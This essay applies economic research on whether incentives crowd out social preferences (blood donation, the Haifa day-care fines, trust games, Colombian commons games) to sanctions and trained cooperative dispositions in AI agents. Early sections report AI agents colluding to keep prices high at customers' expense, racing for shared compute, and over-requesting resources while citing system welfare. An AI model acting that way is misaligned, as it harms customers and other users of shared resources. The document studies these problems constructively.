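# Incentives and social preferences as complements or substitutes in remedies for AI agents

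## Why might sanctions and good dispositions fail to add up?

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually a large language model with access to software tools, that repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, takes it and observes the result. Companies use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and the agents of different companies increasingly deal with each other. Much of the work on agent safety concerns whether a single agent does what its operator, the person or firm it works for, wants. But agents that each serve their own operators well can still do damage together. One remedy is to punish harmful conduct, and another is to build agents that tend to cooperate without any threat of punishment. Among people, the effect of combining these remedies often differs from the sum of their separate effects, because a fine or a payment can weaken the goodwill it was meant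 to supplement or, occasionally, strengthen it.

### Loyal agents, bad results

Suppose five firms each run an agent that depends on the same online service, such as a database that answers queries. The service can handle 20 units of work an hour. Each agent does its own job best with 8 units, so together they request 40, and an automatic throttle slows them all down. These numbers come from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which describes a "race for compute" among five agents. Its throttle multiplies each request by the square of the ratio of capacity to total demand, so each agent gets 8 × (20/40)² = 2 units. If each had requested 4, total demand would have matched capacity and each would have received all 4.

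The agents do not ask for 4 because, under the same formula, each gets more by asking for 8, whatever the others do. If four agents hold back and the fifth asks for 8, total demand is 24 and the fifth gets about 5.6 units, while the others drop to 2.8. If the other four all ask for 8, an agent that holds back gets 1.2 units when it could have had 2. An operator whose agent holds back therefore loses between 0.8 and 1.6 units, depending on how many of the others do the same, yet if all five hold back, every operator gets 2 units more than if all five ask for 8.

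This is the tragedy of the commons, and no one in it has disobeyed an instruction. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government. A team of agents shares a daily pool of credits for an outside service, exhausts it well before the reset, and stalls every task, including those of the agents that used it modestly. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents share an electricity reserve that refills under moderate use, and each agent's only objective is to keep its own supply running. An agent also need not know that it is in a race. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies agents that must repeatedly decide whether to try for a scarce resource, such as a charging slot, without knowing its capacity or how many rivals they have.

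Loyal agents can also do harm by colluding with each other. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which pairs of language-model agents run firms that sell several goods and choose how much of each to produce. Profit-seeking agents in such markets tend to divide the goods between them, which keeps prices up, even though no one has told them to collude. Half of the runs without any governance ended in severe collusion. This benefits the operators at their customers' expense, so an operator has no reason to complain about its agent.

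### The two remedies

A sanction is a penalty attached to breaking a rule. On an AI agent it can take several forms:

- a fine on the operator, which changes the agent's conduct only if the operator rewrites its instructions, retrains it or replaces it;
- a deduction from a score that the agent has instructions to maximise, such as its profit in a simulated market;
- loss of access, as when the database suspends an agent that has drawn more than its share;
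- exclusion by other agents, which refuse to deal with one that has a bad record;
- a penalty during training, when an algorithm adjusts the model so that the penalised conduct becomes rarer.

The last of these, the training penalty, differs from the others because it is gone once training ends, and only a disposition in the agent remains. A hard limit does not belong on the list. If the database cannot deliver more than 4 units to anyone, an agent has no rule to keep or break. Researchers who study rule-governed software agents call this "regimentation" and, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note, distinguish it from enforcement by monitoring and sanctions.

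A built-in disposition is a tendency to cooperate without an external reward or penalty. It comes from training or standing instructions. In the running example, it would lead an agent to ask for 4 units because that is its fair share, even if nobody is watching.

Each remedy has a weakness that makes the other attractive. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint will work, because a firm whose agents respect the shared resource soon loses out to firms whose agents do not. Good intentions can also make outcomes worse. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity. In some runs, their objective was to maximise the welfare of the whole system. Some agents reasoned that this objective justified requesting more than their own task needed, to cover demand elsewhere, and when several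 did so the allocation became less efficient.

Sanctions work only on conduct that somebody can detect and trace. Reid and colleagues point out that each firm's records stop at its own boundary, and that an agent with a bad reputation can return under a new identity unless identities persist. A good disposition would be most useful where no monitor can see what the agent does, so it seems sensible to have both. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that platforms use caps or priority queues when agents monopolise scarce appointment slots. A platform could add such measures, or fines, to whatever disposition the developers had trained into the agents, without either party needing to consult the other.

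### What happens when the effects do not add

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), a survey of the human evidence, opens with a recollection by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s. Friday meetings at the White House regularly ran until eight or nine at night, when the chairman would suggest continuing on Saturday morning. Nobody objected, because the staff knew the work was important and felt important themselves. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and the Saturday meetings almost disappeared.

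If money had simply added to the sense of importance, Saturdays should have become easier to fill. This is only an anecdote, though, and the budget may explain it, since a chairman who must find the money for Saturday overtime may decide that the work can wait until Monday. The anecdote also concerns a reward, but Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a case with a penalty too. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Sick calls on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold over the year before. The commissioner responded by cancelling the firefighters' holiday bonuses, and over the following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Incentives do work in other settings. Tunisian sharecroppers, American windshield installers, and Italian former convicts who faced longer sentences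 for a second offence all responded to them much as the textbooks predict.

An incentive is a change in the material costs or benefits of an action, made to influence behaviour, and a sanction is a negative incentive. A social preference is any motive that leads someone to help others, or to keep a norm, more than their own material payoff would warrant. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes deliberately define the term broadly, to include not only altruism and reciprocity but also the motive of someone who keeps a norm because of the kind of person she would like to be, without particular concern for who benefits. An AI agent's built-in disposition plays the same role, whether or not anything like a motive lies behind it.

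Separability is the assumption that incentives and social preferences affect behaviour independently of each other. If it holds, an incentive changes behaviour only by changing the payoff of an action. If it fails, the incentive also has an indirect effect on behaviour, because it changes social preferences or how strongly they come into play. When the indirect effect opposes the direct one, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect alone. Economists call this crowding out, and they call the incentive and the social preference substitutes, because each has less effect the more there is of the other. When the indirect effect reinforces the direct one, they call it crowding in, and the incentive and the social preference are complements.

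The figures below are invented to illustrate these terms, using the five agents and their database. Each figure is the number of units the agents together cut from their demand of 40. A cut of 20 would bring demand within capacity.

| | Neither remedy | Disposition alone | Sanction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (separability holds) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Weaker (crowding out) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
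| Weaker still (strong crowding out) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Stronger (crowding in) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 20 |

Under crowding out, the sanction adds 4 units to the restraint of well-disposed agents, compared with 8 for indifferent ones. The good disposition also adds less restraint when the sanction is in place, 2 units instead of 6. Under strong crowding out, the sanction reduces the restraint of well-disposed agents from 6 units to 4. The bottom row is the only one in which the throttle never comes on.

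The first three columns are the same in every row. A developer who tests the disposition without sanctions and a platform that tests its sanctions on indifferent agents therefore cannot tell which row they are in, even if both run their tests perfectly. Finding out requires testing the sanctions on agents that have the disposition.

### Titmuss and the economists

Economists had long set such complications aside deliberately. John Stuart Mill wrote that political economy considers man solely as a being who desires wealth, and David Hume advised that in designing a government one should suppose every man a knave. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Kranton, 2019), a review of a later book by Bowles, recounts his argument that these thinkers saw this as a prudent working assumption, not a true description of people. Bowles objects that the assumption can do harm, because rules designed for selfish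 people may help make people selfish.

The modern dispute began with Richard Titmuss's comparison of blood donation in Britain, where donors received only a cup of tea, and the United States, where blood was also traded. *The Gift of Blood* (Titmuss 1971) estimated that about half of the American supply in 1965–67, including plasma, was bought and sold, and that only 7% came from people who gave freely to strangers. The trade was also dangerous. In one American study of 68 heart-surgery patients, 53% of those who received mostly commercial blood contracted hepatitis, compared with none of those who received mostly volunteers' blood.

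That finding does not bear on crowding out, because people who need the money have a reason to hide an illness whether or not payment changes volunteers' motives. Titmuss's more ambitious claim was that payment does change them. Once some people sell blood, he argued, giving it no longer means the same thing, and the impulse to give weakens. Solow, in *Blood and Thunder* (1971), accepted the point about hepatitis but found the rest far-fetched. He wrote that the market in blood had played no part in any of his own many failures to turn up at the local Bloodmobile. He suspected that the causation ran the other way, and that buying and selling had spread in America because volunteers had not supplied enough. He also wanted to know about other countries, such as Sweden, which bought all its blood.

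Kenneth Arrow objected more generally that adding a market to a voluntary system takes away nobody's right to give, and that altruism is a scarce resource that society should not use up recklessly. Singer (1973), in *Altruism and Commerce*, replied that altruism may be a capacity that is maintained by use rather than depleted by it. He also noted that donations in England and Wales had risen by 277% between 1948 and 1968, while unpaid giving had nearly vanished in Japan, which began to pay donors in 1951. Singer was right that Arrow had no more evidence for his view of altruism than Titmuss had for the opposite one. But these trends don't establish that payment reduces voluntary giving because, as Solow argued, countries start to pay when they have too few volunteers. Titmuss had more influence on governments than on economists. According to Healy's *Last Best Gifts*, Titmuss's book prompted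 the United States to reorganise its blood supply along voluntary lines.

The argument initially lacked experimental evidence, and later experiments on blood donation had mixed results. Mellström and Johannesson (2005), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, found that offering payment cut the supply of women donors by almost half but had no significant effect on men. The loss among women disappeared when donors could give the payment to charity. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, pooled five randomised studies and found no clear effect of incentives. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with an incentive, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.63. They add that larger studies did not reproduce the difference between women and men, and that Titmuss, contrary to popular belief, never predicted that payment would reduce the quantity of blood.

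Bowles and Polanía-Reyes observe that in 1971 there was little hard evidence that social preferences influence behaviour much, and even less that incentives undermine them. By 2012 they could survey fifty experiments, in which incentives often weakened social preferences (crowding out) and less often strengthened them (crowding in). In the best-known experiment, day-care centres in Haifa introduced a fine for late parents, and more parents came late. A study by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), which Kranton describes, is closer to the case of the five agents and their database. Villagers in rural Colombia played a game modelled on a real problem they faced, a forest that everyone can harvest and that yields most to the group if each person takes little. At first they took much less than purely self-interested players would. The researchers then let some groups talk, and these groups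 took slightly less than before. Other groups faced a fine for taking too much. Their harvest fell for the first few rounds and then rose to the self-interested level, well above what it had been before the fine.

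## How is crowding modelled and measured?

The fine in the Colombian forest game is easy to judge because the villagers ended up taking more with it than without it. More often, a sanction does improve behaviour, and to judge it we have to predict how much behaviour would have improved if social preferences had not changed. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes derive this prediction from a small model, which also separates the effect of an incentive's presence from the effect of its size.

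### The terms of the model

The model concerns one member of a community of identical people, each of whom can contribute to a project that benefits them all. The contribution might be money or work or, as with the villagers and the agents that share a database, restraint. The member chooses the contribution, a, that gives the highest value of

u = φA − g(a) + as + av

where

- φA is the member's benefit from the project: A is the sum of everyone's contributions, and φ is what each member gains from each unit, whoever contributed it;
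- g(a) is the cost of contributing, which rises more and more steeply, so that the tenth unit costs more to give up than the first;
- as is the incentive, a payment of s for each unit contributed;
- av is the weight of the member's values, where v is whatever makes a unit worth contributing apart from its material payoff.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes write s as a subsidy, but their algebra also covers a fine of s for each unit by which someone falls short of a required amount, because the fine changes the gain from one more unit in the same way. However, Bowles and Hwang (2008) note in *Social preferences and public economics* that bonuses and fines both crowd out social preferences in experiments, but typically to different degrees, so an estimate from a bonus does not carry over to a fine.

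If separability held, v would be a fixed number. The model instead lets it depend on the incentive:

v = λ0(1 + λc·D + λm·s)

Here D is 1 if there is an incentive and 0 if there is none. The baseline, λ0, is the strength of the member's social preferences without an incentive. The categorical effect, λc, is the proportion by which an incentive of any size changes that baseline just by being present. If λc is −0.5, even a trivial fine halves the baseline. The marginal effect, λm, is the further change for each unit of s. Negative values of λc and λm mean crowding out, positive values mean crowding in, and separability means both are zero.

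The model does not explain why λc or λm might be negative. An incentive may reveal something unwelcome about whoever sets it, suggest that self-interest is acceptable, or feel like an attempt at control. The model also treats preferences as state-dependent, so they weaken while the incentive is in force and return when it is removed. Lasting changes in what people value need a separate model of learning, so Hwang and Bowles (2017) distinguish "behavioral" from "cultural" crowding out in *Incentives, Socialization, and Civic Preferences*.

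### Why the two become substitutes

A member keeps contributing as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs, and stops where the two are equal. Writing g′(a) for the cost of the last unit, the chosen contribution satisfies

g′(a) = φ + s + λ0(1 + λc·D + λm·s)

The right-hand side is what the member gains from the last unit: their own share of the project's benefit, the incentive, and the satisfaction of their values. Under separability, these three amounts are independent. Otherwise, s appears both on its own and inside the bracket, where λ0 multiplies it.

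Suppose a sanctioner introduces an incentive of size s where there was none. The right-hand side changes by

s + λ0(λc + λm·s)

The standalone s is the incentive's direct effect, and the rest is its indirect effect through values. When λc and λm are negative, the indirect effect works against the direct one. It grows in proportion to λ0, so it is zero for an indifferent person and large for someone who cares a great deal. The incentive also reduces the effect of stronger values. An extra unit of λ0 adds a full unit to the right-hand side if there is no incentive, but only 1 + λc + λm·s if there is one. Incentives and values are therefore substitutes when λc and λm are negative, and by the same algebra they are complements when both are positive.

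The prediction that crowding is strongest where λ0 is large is as much an assumption as a result, because the model has the incentive remove a proportion of a person's values. In Bowles and Hwang's earlier version, an incentive removes a fixed amount regardless of the baseline, and there is no categorical effect. Some evidence supports the proportional version. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite an experiment by Bohnet and Baytelman in which American senior executives decided how much to return to a partner who had trusted them with money. When the partner could punish low returns, the executives who returned less were those who had been generous in a separate game where they divided a sum. Carpenter and Myers studied volunteer firefighters and found that small stipends raised turnout among those who did not care about their public image and had no detectable effect on those who did.

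Both versions also leave out people who cooperate only while others cooperate. In the Bowles and Polanía-Reyes model φ is constant, so nobody's choice depends on what the others do, but these conditional cooperators turn out to matter in Colombia.

### A worked example

Let a, an AI agent's restraint, be the number of units of a shared resource that it leaves for others. The cost of restraint is g(a) = a²/2, so the last unit costs a, and the agent's restraint equals the right-hand side of the equation above. Let φ = 2, λ0 = 4, λc = −0.5 and λm = 0. Any sanction then halves the force of the agent's disposition, and a larger sanction doesn't weaken it further.

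With no sanction, restraint is 2 + 0 + 4 = 6. With a sanction of 1, it is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The sanction adds one unit through the agent's payoff but removes two through its disposition, so the agent shows less restraint than with no sanction, which is strong crowding out. With a sanction of 3, restraint is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, which is more than 6 but less than the 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 that separability predicts. A sanction of 2 breaks even, leaving restraint at 6.

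People sometimes show the same dip and recovery. In an experiment by Heyman and Ariely, participants said they were much less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but more willing for a moderate payment. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate from these answers that the mere presence of payment cut willingness by 27 percent.

The table keeps the sanction at 3 and varies the strength of the agent's disposition.

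| Baseline disposition (λ0) | Restraint with no sanction | Restraint with a sanction of 3 | Prediction under separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 | 13 |

The sanction has its full effect on the indifferent agent and less on each agent below it, and in the last row it does net harm. But the best-disposed agents show the most restraint with or without the sanction, so in this example a good disposition remains useful despite crowding out.

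With marginal crowding out alone, λc is zero, and if λm is −0.1, each unit of sanction removes a tenth of the original disposition. For the agent with λ0 = 4, each unit of sanction then adds 0.6 units of restraint instead of 1, and a sanction of 3 brings restraint to 7.8. Restraint does not dip at the start, because a very small sanction removes very little of the disposition, but the shortfall grows with the sanction. If λm were below −0.25, every increase in the sanction would reduce this agent's restraint. The right size for a sanction therefore depends heavily on which kind of crowding out is at work.

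### The right comparison

The sanction of 3 raises the agent's restraint from 6 to 7, which rules out only strong crowding out. To detect weaker crowding out, a sanctioner would need to compare the observed restraint of 7 with the 9 that separability predicts. A sanctioner who looked only at the increase might conclude that the sanction had left the agent's disposition intact, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call a common misinterpretation of experimental results.

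An often easier way to apply the same test is to subtract the restraint a purely self-interested agent would show from the restraint the actual agent shows. Under separability, the sanction leaves this excess unchanged. If the excess shrinks there is crowding out, and if it grows there is crowding in. For example, a self-interested agent might show 2 units of restraint without the sanction and 5 with it, while the actual agent shows 6 without it and 7 with it. The excess falls from 4 to 2, so there is crowding out.

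Either way, researchers need to know the self-interested level both with and without the incentive. For people, they have to calculate it from the payoffs, which they can do in a laboratory game but seldom outside one. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes complain that many experiments do not establish it even in the laboratory. For AI agents, it may be possible to measure the level more directly. A developer who can produce a version of the agent without the cooperative disposition can run that version under the sanction and observe its behaviour.

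An incentive can also fall short of its expected effect for reasons other than crowding out. Very large rewards can make people too agitated to perform well, and stiff penalties for tax evasion can reveal that evasion is common. Neither case involves a change in people's values, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes exclude such cases from their survey.

### A bonus for the highest contributor

*Relative Rewards within Team-Based Compensation* (Irlenbusch and Ruchala, 2006) describes an experiment that allows the full calculation. Its 192 German students played a public goods game, in which each player usually gains by holding back but the group gains most if everyone contributes. In this version, the payoffs made it worthwhile even for a selfish player to contribute 25 units. Some teams received only team pay, while in others the highest contributor also won a bonus of either 12 (low) or 60 (high).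 The figures are from Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, except for the last row, which is calculated by subtraction.

| Average contribution | No bonus | Bonus of 12 | Bonus of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested prediction | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| Prediction under separability | 37.04 | 42.04 | 62.04 |
| Observed | 37.04 | 38.27 | 53.12 |
| Observed excess over self-interest | 12.04 | 8.27 | 3.12 |

The high bonus raised contributions by 16 units, but it should have raised them by 25. A manager who looked only at the observed contributions would miss this shortfall. The students had been contributing about 50% more than self-interest required, but under the high bonus they contributed only what it required, within the margin of error. The low bonus made no statistically significant difference to contributions.

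To divide the loss into its two parts, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes draw a straight line through the results for the two bonuses. Contributions rise by 14.85 units as the bonus rises by 48, a slope of 0.31. For self-interested players, and therefore under separability, the slope would be 25/60, or 0.42. The observed slope is 26 percent lower, which is the estimate of marginal crowding out. Extended back to a bonus of almost nothing, the line gives a contribution of 34.55, but students with no bonus contributed 37.04. The estimate of categorical crowding out is therefore that the mere presence of a bonus lowers contributions by 2.49, or 21 percent of the original excess of 12.04.

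The two percentages cannot be added or compared, because one is a share of the bonus's effect and the other is a share of the students' initial generosity. The high bonus reduced excess contributions by 8.9 units, of which about 2.5 were categorical and 6.4 marginal.

These estimates are fragile. A straight line fits any two points, so the data cannot show whether the true relationship is straight, and the categorical estimate depends entirely on extending the line below a bonus of 12. If the relationship bends there, the whole loss could be marginal. The self-interested prediction is also open to doubt. When Irlenbusch and Ruchala kept the individual bonus but removed the team pay, students put in less effort than self-interest predicted. Competing for a prize may motivate people less than the theory predicts, in which case some of the shortfall in the table has nothing to do with social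 preferences. Or students may have held back to avoid spoiling their rivals' chances, which would itself be a social preference.

The design also limits what the result implies for sanctions. Only one team member could win the bonus, so teammates had to compete for it, and Irlenbusch and Ruchala attribute the loss of voluntary cooperation to this competition. A fine that everybody can avoid by behaving well does not make people compete with each other.

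### A fine for taking too much

Cardenas (2004), in *Norms from outside and from inside*, tested a fine, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes interpret the result as crowding in. The participants were 265 rural Colombians who depended on local ecosystems, and they played in groups of five. The same economist describes the game in detail in *Social Norms and Behavior in the Local Commons* (Cárdenas, 2009). In every round, each player takes between one and eight units from a common pool. Each additional unit, up to the eighth, benefits the player who takes it but reduces the earnings of each of the other four by 20 points. If everyone takes eight, each earns 320 points. If everyone takes one, each earns 758, but a player is then tempted to take eight, because doing so while the others take one earns 880.

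Some groups then faced a low fine and others a high one, with a one-in-five chance of inspection. *Institutions influence preferences* (Rodríguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas, 2007), which analyses an experiment of the same design, gives the fines as 50 and 175 points for every unit beyond the first. The expected fine for an extra unit was therefore 10 points under the low fine and 35 under the high one. For a player already taking x units, the private gain from taking slightly more is 40 − 5x points per unit. This gain is zero when x is 8, 10 when x is 6 and 35 when x is 1, so a self-interested player should take eight units with no fine, six with the low fine and one with the high fine.

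Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that without a fine, Cardenas's villagers took 44 percent less than the self-interested amount. The low fine reduced the self-interested amount, and the villagers took 55 percent less than this lower amount. Since 55 is a quarter more than 44, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that the fine made the villagers' social preferences 25 percent more salient, a case of categorical crowding in. The extra effect of the high fine was less than 6 percent of what self-interest predicted, which they count as marginal crowding out. Cardenas's own interpretation is that the fine hardly worked as an incentive and instead alerted people that they were sharing something.

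The self-interested benchmark also changes the interpretation of another of Cardenas's results. Some groups faced no fine but could talk for a few minutes in each round, and they ended up harvesting about as much as the groups with fines. But talking did not make overuse more expensive, so the self-interested amount in those groups stayed the same, and social preferences accounted for far more of their restraint than in the groups with fines.

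The claim of crowding in depends on measuring restraint in percentages, so it is less secure than it looks. Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues report average extraction in units, using data from 64 groups.

| Units per player | No fine | Low fine | High fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested prediction | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Observed | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Observed restraint beyond self-interest | 3.4 | 3.3 | −1.3 |

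As a percentage of the self-interested amount, restraint rises from about 43% without a fine to about 55% with the low fine, almost exactly the figures for Cardenas's villagers. But restraint barely changes in units, which is how the model of Bowles and Polanía-Reyes adds its terms. If the effects were separable in that model, the low fine should have cut extraction by 2 units, and it cut it by 1.9.

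The percentages have some merit, since nobody could take less than one unit, and people who were already taking one or two could not cut back by two. Without a fine, the players' choices were spread almost evenly from one to eight. If the spread had been perfectly even, and everyone had then cut two units or as many as they could, the average would have been about 2.9. The observed average of 2.7 is slightly lower, which allows for some crowding in, but much less than 25 percent. The lower limit also makes the result for the high fine hard to interpret. Self-interest predicts the lowest possible extraction, so any mistake by a player raises the average and looks like crowding out.

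Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues get a far larger estimate of crowding in because they change the prediction of how self-interested players behave. Their statistical model assumes that players choose better options only somewhat more often than worse ones, rather than that self-interested players find the best choice. It sorts players into three types: selfish players, cooperators who feel guilty whenever they overuse the pool, and cooperators whose guilt fades when others overuse it. Fitted to the data, the model classes 88 percent of players as selfish before any fine and about 80 percent as cooperators with a fine of either size. In this model, the players' moderate extraction before the fine mostly reflects erratic choice (someone who picked at random between one and eight would average 4.5), whereas Bowles and Polanía-Reyes count it as evidence of social preferences.

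The researchers then simulated the fines while holding the mix of types at its original level. The low fine had no perceptible effect, and the high fine lowered extraction only from 4.6 units to 4.1. They conclude that a change in preferences explains the whole effect of the low fine and 78 percent of the effect of the high one. Nearly the same behaviour can therefore imply that the low fine's indirect effect was all of its effect, a small addition to its direct effect, or zero, depending on the assumed response of selfish villagers to an expected cost of 10 points. The fitted model seems more realistic than the assumption of perfect self-interest because it reproduces the spread of individual choices. It also fitted the data much better than a version in which preferences could not change.

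Even so, the fine may not have caused the change in behaviour. Before introducing it, the experimenter explained that the group would earn most if everyone took one unit. Some groups then voted against the fine, so their payoffs stayed the same. Their extraction still fell sharply at first and averaged 3.7 units over the remaining rounds, although the restraint faded as the game went on. Comparing groups with and without a fine therefore mixes the effect of the fine with the effect of the explanation, and λc includes both. Separating them would require groups that hear the explanation but are never told about a fine.

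## Why do sanctions sometimes weaken the motive to cooperate?

Crowding out has at least four possible causes. People may think worse of whoever chose the sanction, start to treat a duty as something they can pay to avoid, resist being controlled, or find that cooperating no longer shows others that they are decent people. The cause matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. If people think worse of whoever chose the sanction, having a neutral party set the fine might help, but that would achieve little if they have come to see the fine as a price.

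Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments. About half are consistent with a change in how people see the situation, 29 percent with bad news about the sanctioner, and 25 percent with resistance to control. Many are consistent with more than one of these explanations because few researchers designed their experiments to distinguish between them.

### Bad news about the sanctioner

Someone usually chooses to impose a sanction, and the person who faces it can learn something from that choice. An employer who announces a penalty for slacking may reveal that she expects slacking, that she cares only about her own profit, or that the work is unpleasant. Workers who would have worked harder in return for trust or fair treatment then have less reason to do so.

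*Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003) tested this with 238 students at the University of Bonn, who played a game once, in anonymous pairs. An investor and a trustee each started with 10 units. The investor sent the trustee any part of her 10, the experimenter tripled it, and the trustee returned as much as he liked. The investor also stated how much she wanted back. In some pairs, she could commit to fining the trustee 4 units if he returned less than that. She did not receive the fine, and the trustee knew whether she had chosen to impose it when he decided how much to return. A selfish trustee would return nothing without a fine, and at most 4 units with one.

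| Averages per pair | No fine available | Fine imposed | Fine available but declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Sent by the investor | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Returned by the trustee | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Investor's final earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Investors who chose not to impose the fine earned 50 percent more than those who imposed it. They had also sent more, and trustees tend to repay generosity, but this does not explain the whole difference. Fehr and Rockenbach estimate that, for the same amounts sent and demanded, imposing the fine reduced the amount trustees returned by 4.56 units.

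The difference has two sources. Compared with trustees in pairs where no fine was available, trustees returned a smaller share when the investor imposed the fine and a larger share when she had the option but declined it. These effects partly cancel out. Investors in the 45 pairs with the option earned about 10.7 units on average, not far below the 11.3 earned by investors who never had it. Trustees therefore seem to have responded more to what they learned from the investor's choice than to the mere availability of a fine.

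The effect of the fine also seemed to depend on how much the investor demanded. Returning two thirds of the tripled amount gives both players equal earnings, so Fehr and Rockenbach treat any larger demand as greedy. When demands were greedy, trustees returned 22% of the tripled amount if the investor set a fine and 60.1% if the investor declined to. When demands were modest, they returned 35.2% and 43%, a difference that could easily be chance. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that a fine destroys goodwill mainly when the sanctioner uses it to take an unfair share. The evidence for this contrast is thin because only 15 investors declined the fine and each comparison uses only some of them. The fine may also have done some harm when demands were modest.

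Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new investors graphs of how earlier trustees had behaved with and without the fine, and 34 still imposed it, about the same proportion as before. The researchers infer that these investors wanted to punish cheats even at a cost to themselves. The pattern extends beyond students. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a version of the experiment that Fehr and List ran with 126 Costa Rican chief executives and 76 students, in which pairs earned the most when the investor could use the fine but didn't, and the least when the investor used it.

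### Sanctions that nobody chose

If the threat of a fine weakened cooperation only because it revealed something bad about the investor, a fine she had not chosen should do no harm. Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005) tested this in *When Punishment Fails* by adding a condition to Fehr and Rockenbach's game. In some pairs the investor decided whether to threaten the fine, as before. In others the decision was random, and the trustee knew this. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that 532 American students took part.

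Who or what had imposed the threat did not affect how trustees responded. Without a threat, trustees most often returned something, but less than the investor had asked for. Under threat, they made this choice least often. If the fine was large compared with the request, most trustees returned the full amount requested, and if it was small, the most common choice was to return nothing. Houser and colleagues conclude that a threat leads people to calculate what earns them the most instead of considering what they ought to return.

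This result is consistent with Fehr and Rockenbach's finding about greed. Almost all the investors whose results Houser and colleagues analysed had asked for a fair share or less, and Fehr and Rockenbach had found no significant harm from the fine in such cases. But the result suggests another explanation for the harm that Fehr and Rockenbach found when demands were greedy. Their fine was always 4 units, which was usually too small to enforce a greedy demand. A trustee who has received 30 units and faces a demand for 25 is 21 units better off if he returns nothing and pays the fine. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015) give some support to this explanation in *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*. They reproduced the harm from punishment in a similar game and found that it disappeared when the punishment was more powerful.

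A trustee who calculates his profit would disobey if the fine were weak, but keeping everything would be even more profitable with no fine. The fine's weakness therefore cannot explain why he returns less than he would without one. Something about the fine must make him more inclined to calculate.

### From duty to price

People behave differently towards a friend, a shopkeeper and an employer, and they use clues to decide which kind of situation they are in. What the situation is called can be enough of a clue. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which one student proposed how to divide a sum and another could accept the division or refuse it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers offered less when the experimenters called the game an "exchange" between a "seller" and a "buyer". An incentive may be a similar clue, suggesting that people in this kind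 of situation look after their own interests and that nobody will think worse of them for it.

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa that closed at 4 p.m. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random posted a notice that parents who came more than ten minutes late would owe 10 shekels per child, a little under three dollars. The owner added the fines to the monthly bill, and the teacher who stayed behind received nothing extra. Twelve weeks later, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The averages below come from Gneezy and Rustichini's figures for each centre.

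| Late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour, which a considerate person does not ask for too often. Once it had a price, they could buy as much as they wanted without guilt. The fine was also reasonable. Parents rarely came later than half past four, and a babysitter in Haifa charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a very late parent paid about what a babysitter would have charged for the same time.

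But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve guilt. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so they could not know what would happen if they were late too often. The centre might even refuse to keep the child. When the centre introduced a small fine, parents concluded that this was the worst it would do. Even perfectly selfish parents would then come late more often, and they would keep doing so after the fine ended because they would still believe the centre was lenient. If so, the fine did not crowd out any social preference. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

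Some details favour this second explanation. Late pickups dipped to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, then climbed to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks, as one would expect if parents were cautiously testing what they could get away with. A new attitude might also take a few weeks to spread, however. The price explanation also fits the last four weeks poorly, because the teacher's time was free again and parents should have gone back to treating it as a favour. To explain why they didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another social norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

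Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) later repeated the study in ten centres and recorded how late each family was. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* reports that lateness rose under the fine, as before, and rose again after the fine ended. The increase was larger in families that had often been late before the fine. If the fine worked by destroying a sense of duty, one might expect the most punctual families to change most, since they presumably had the strongest sense of duty to lose. But those families may also have had less use for the extra time.

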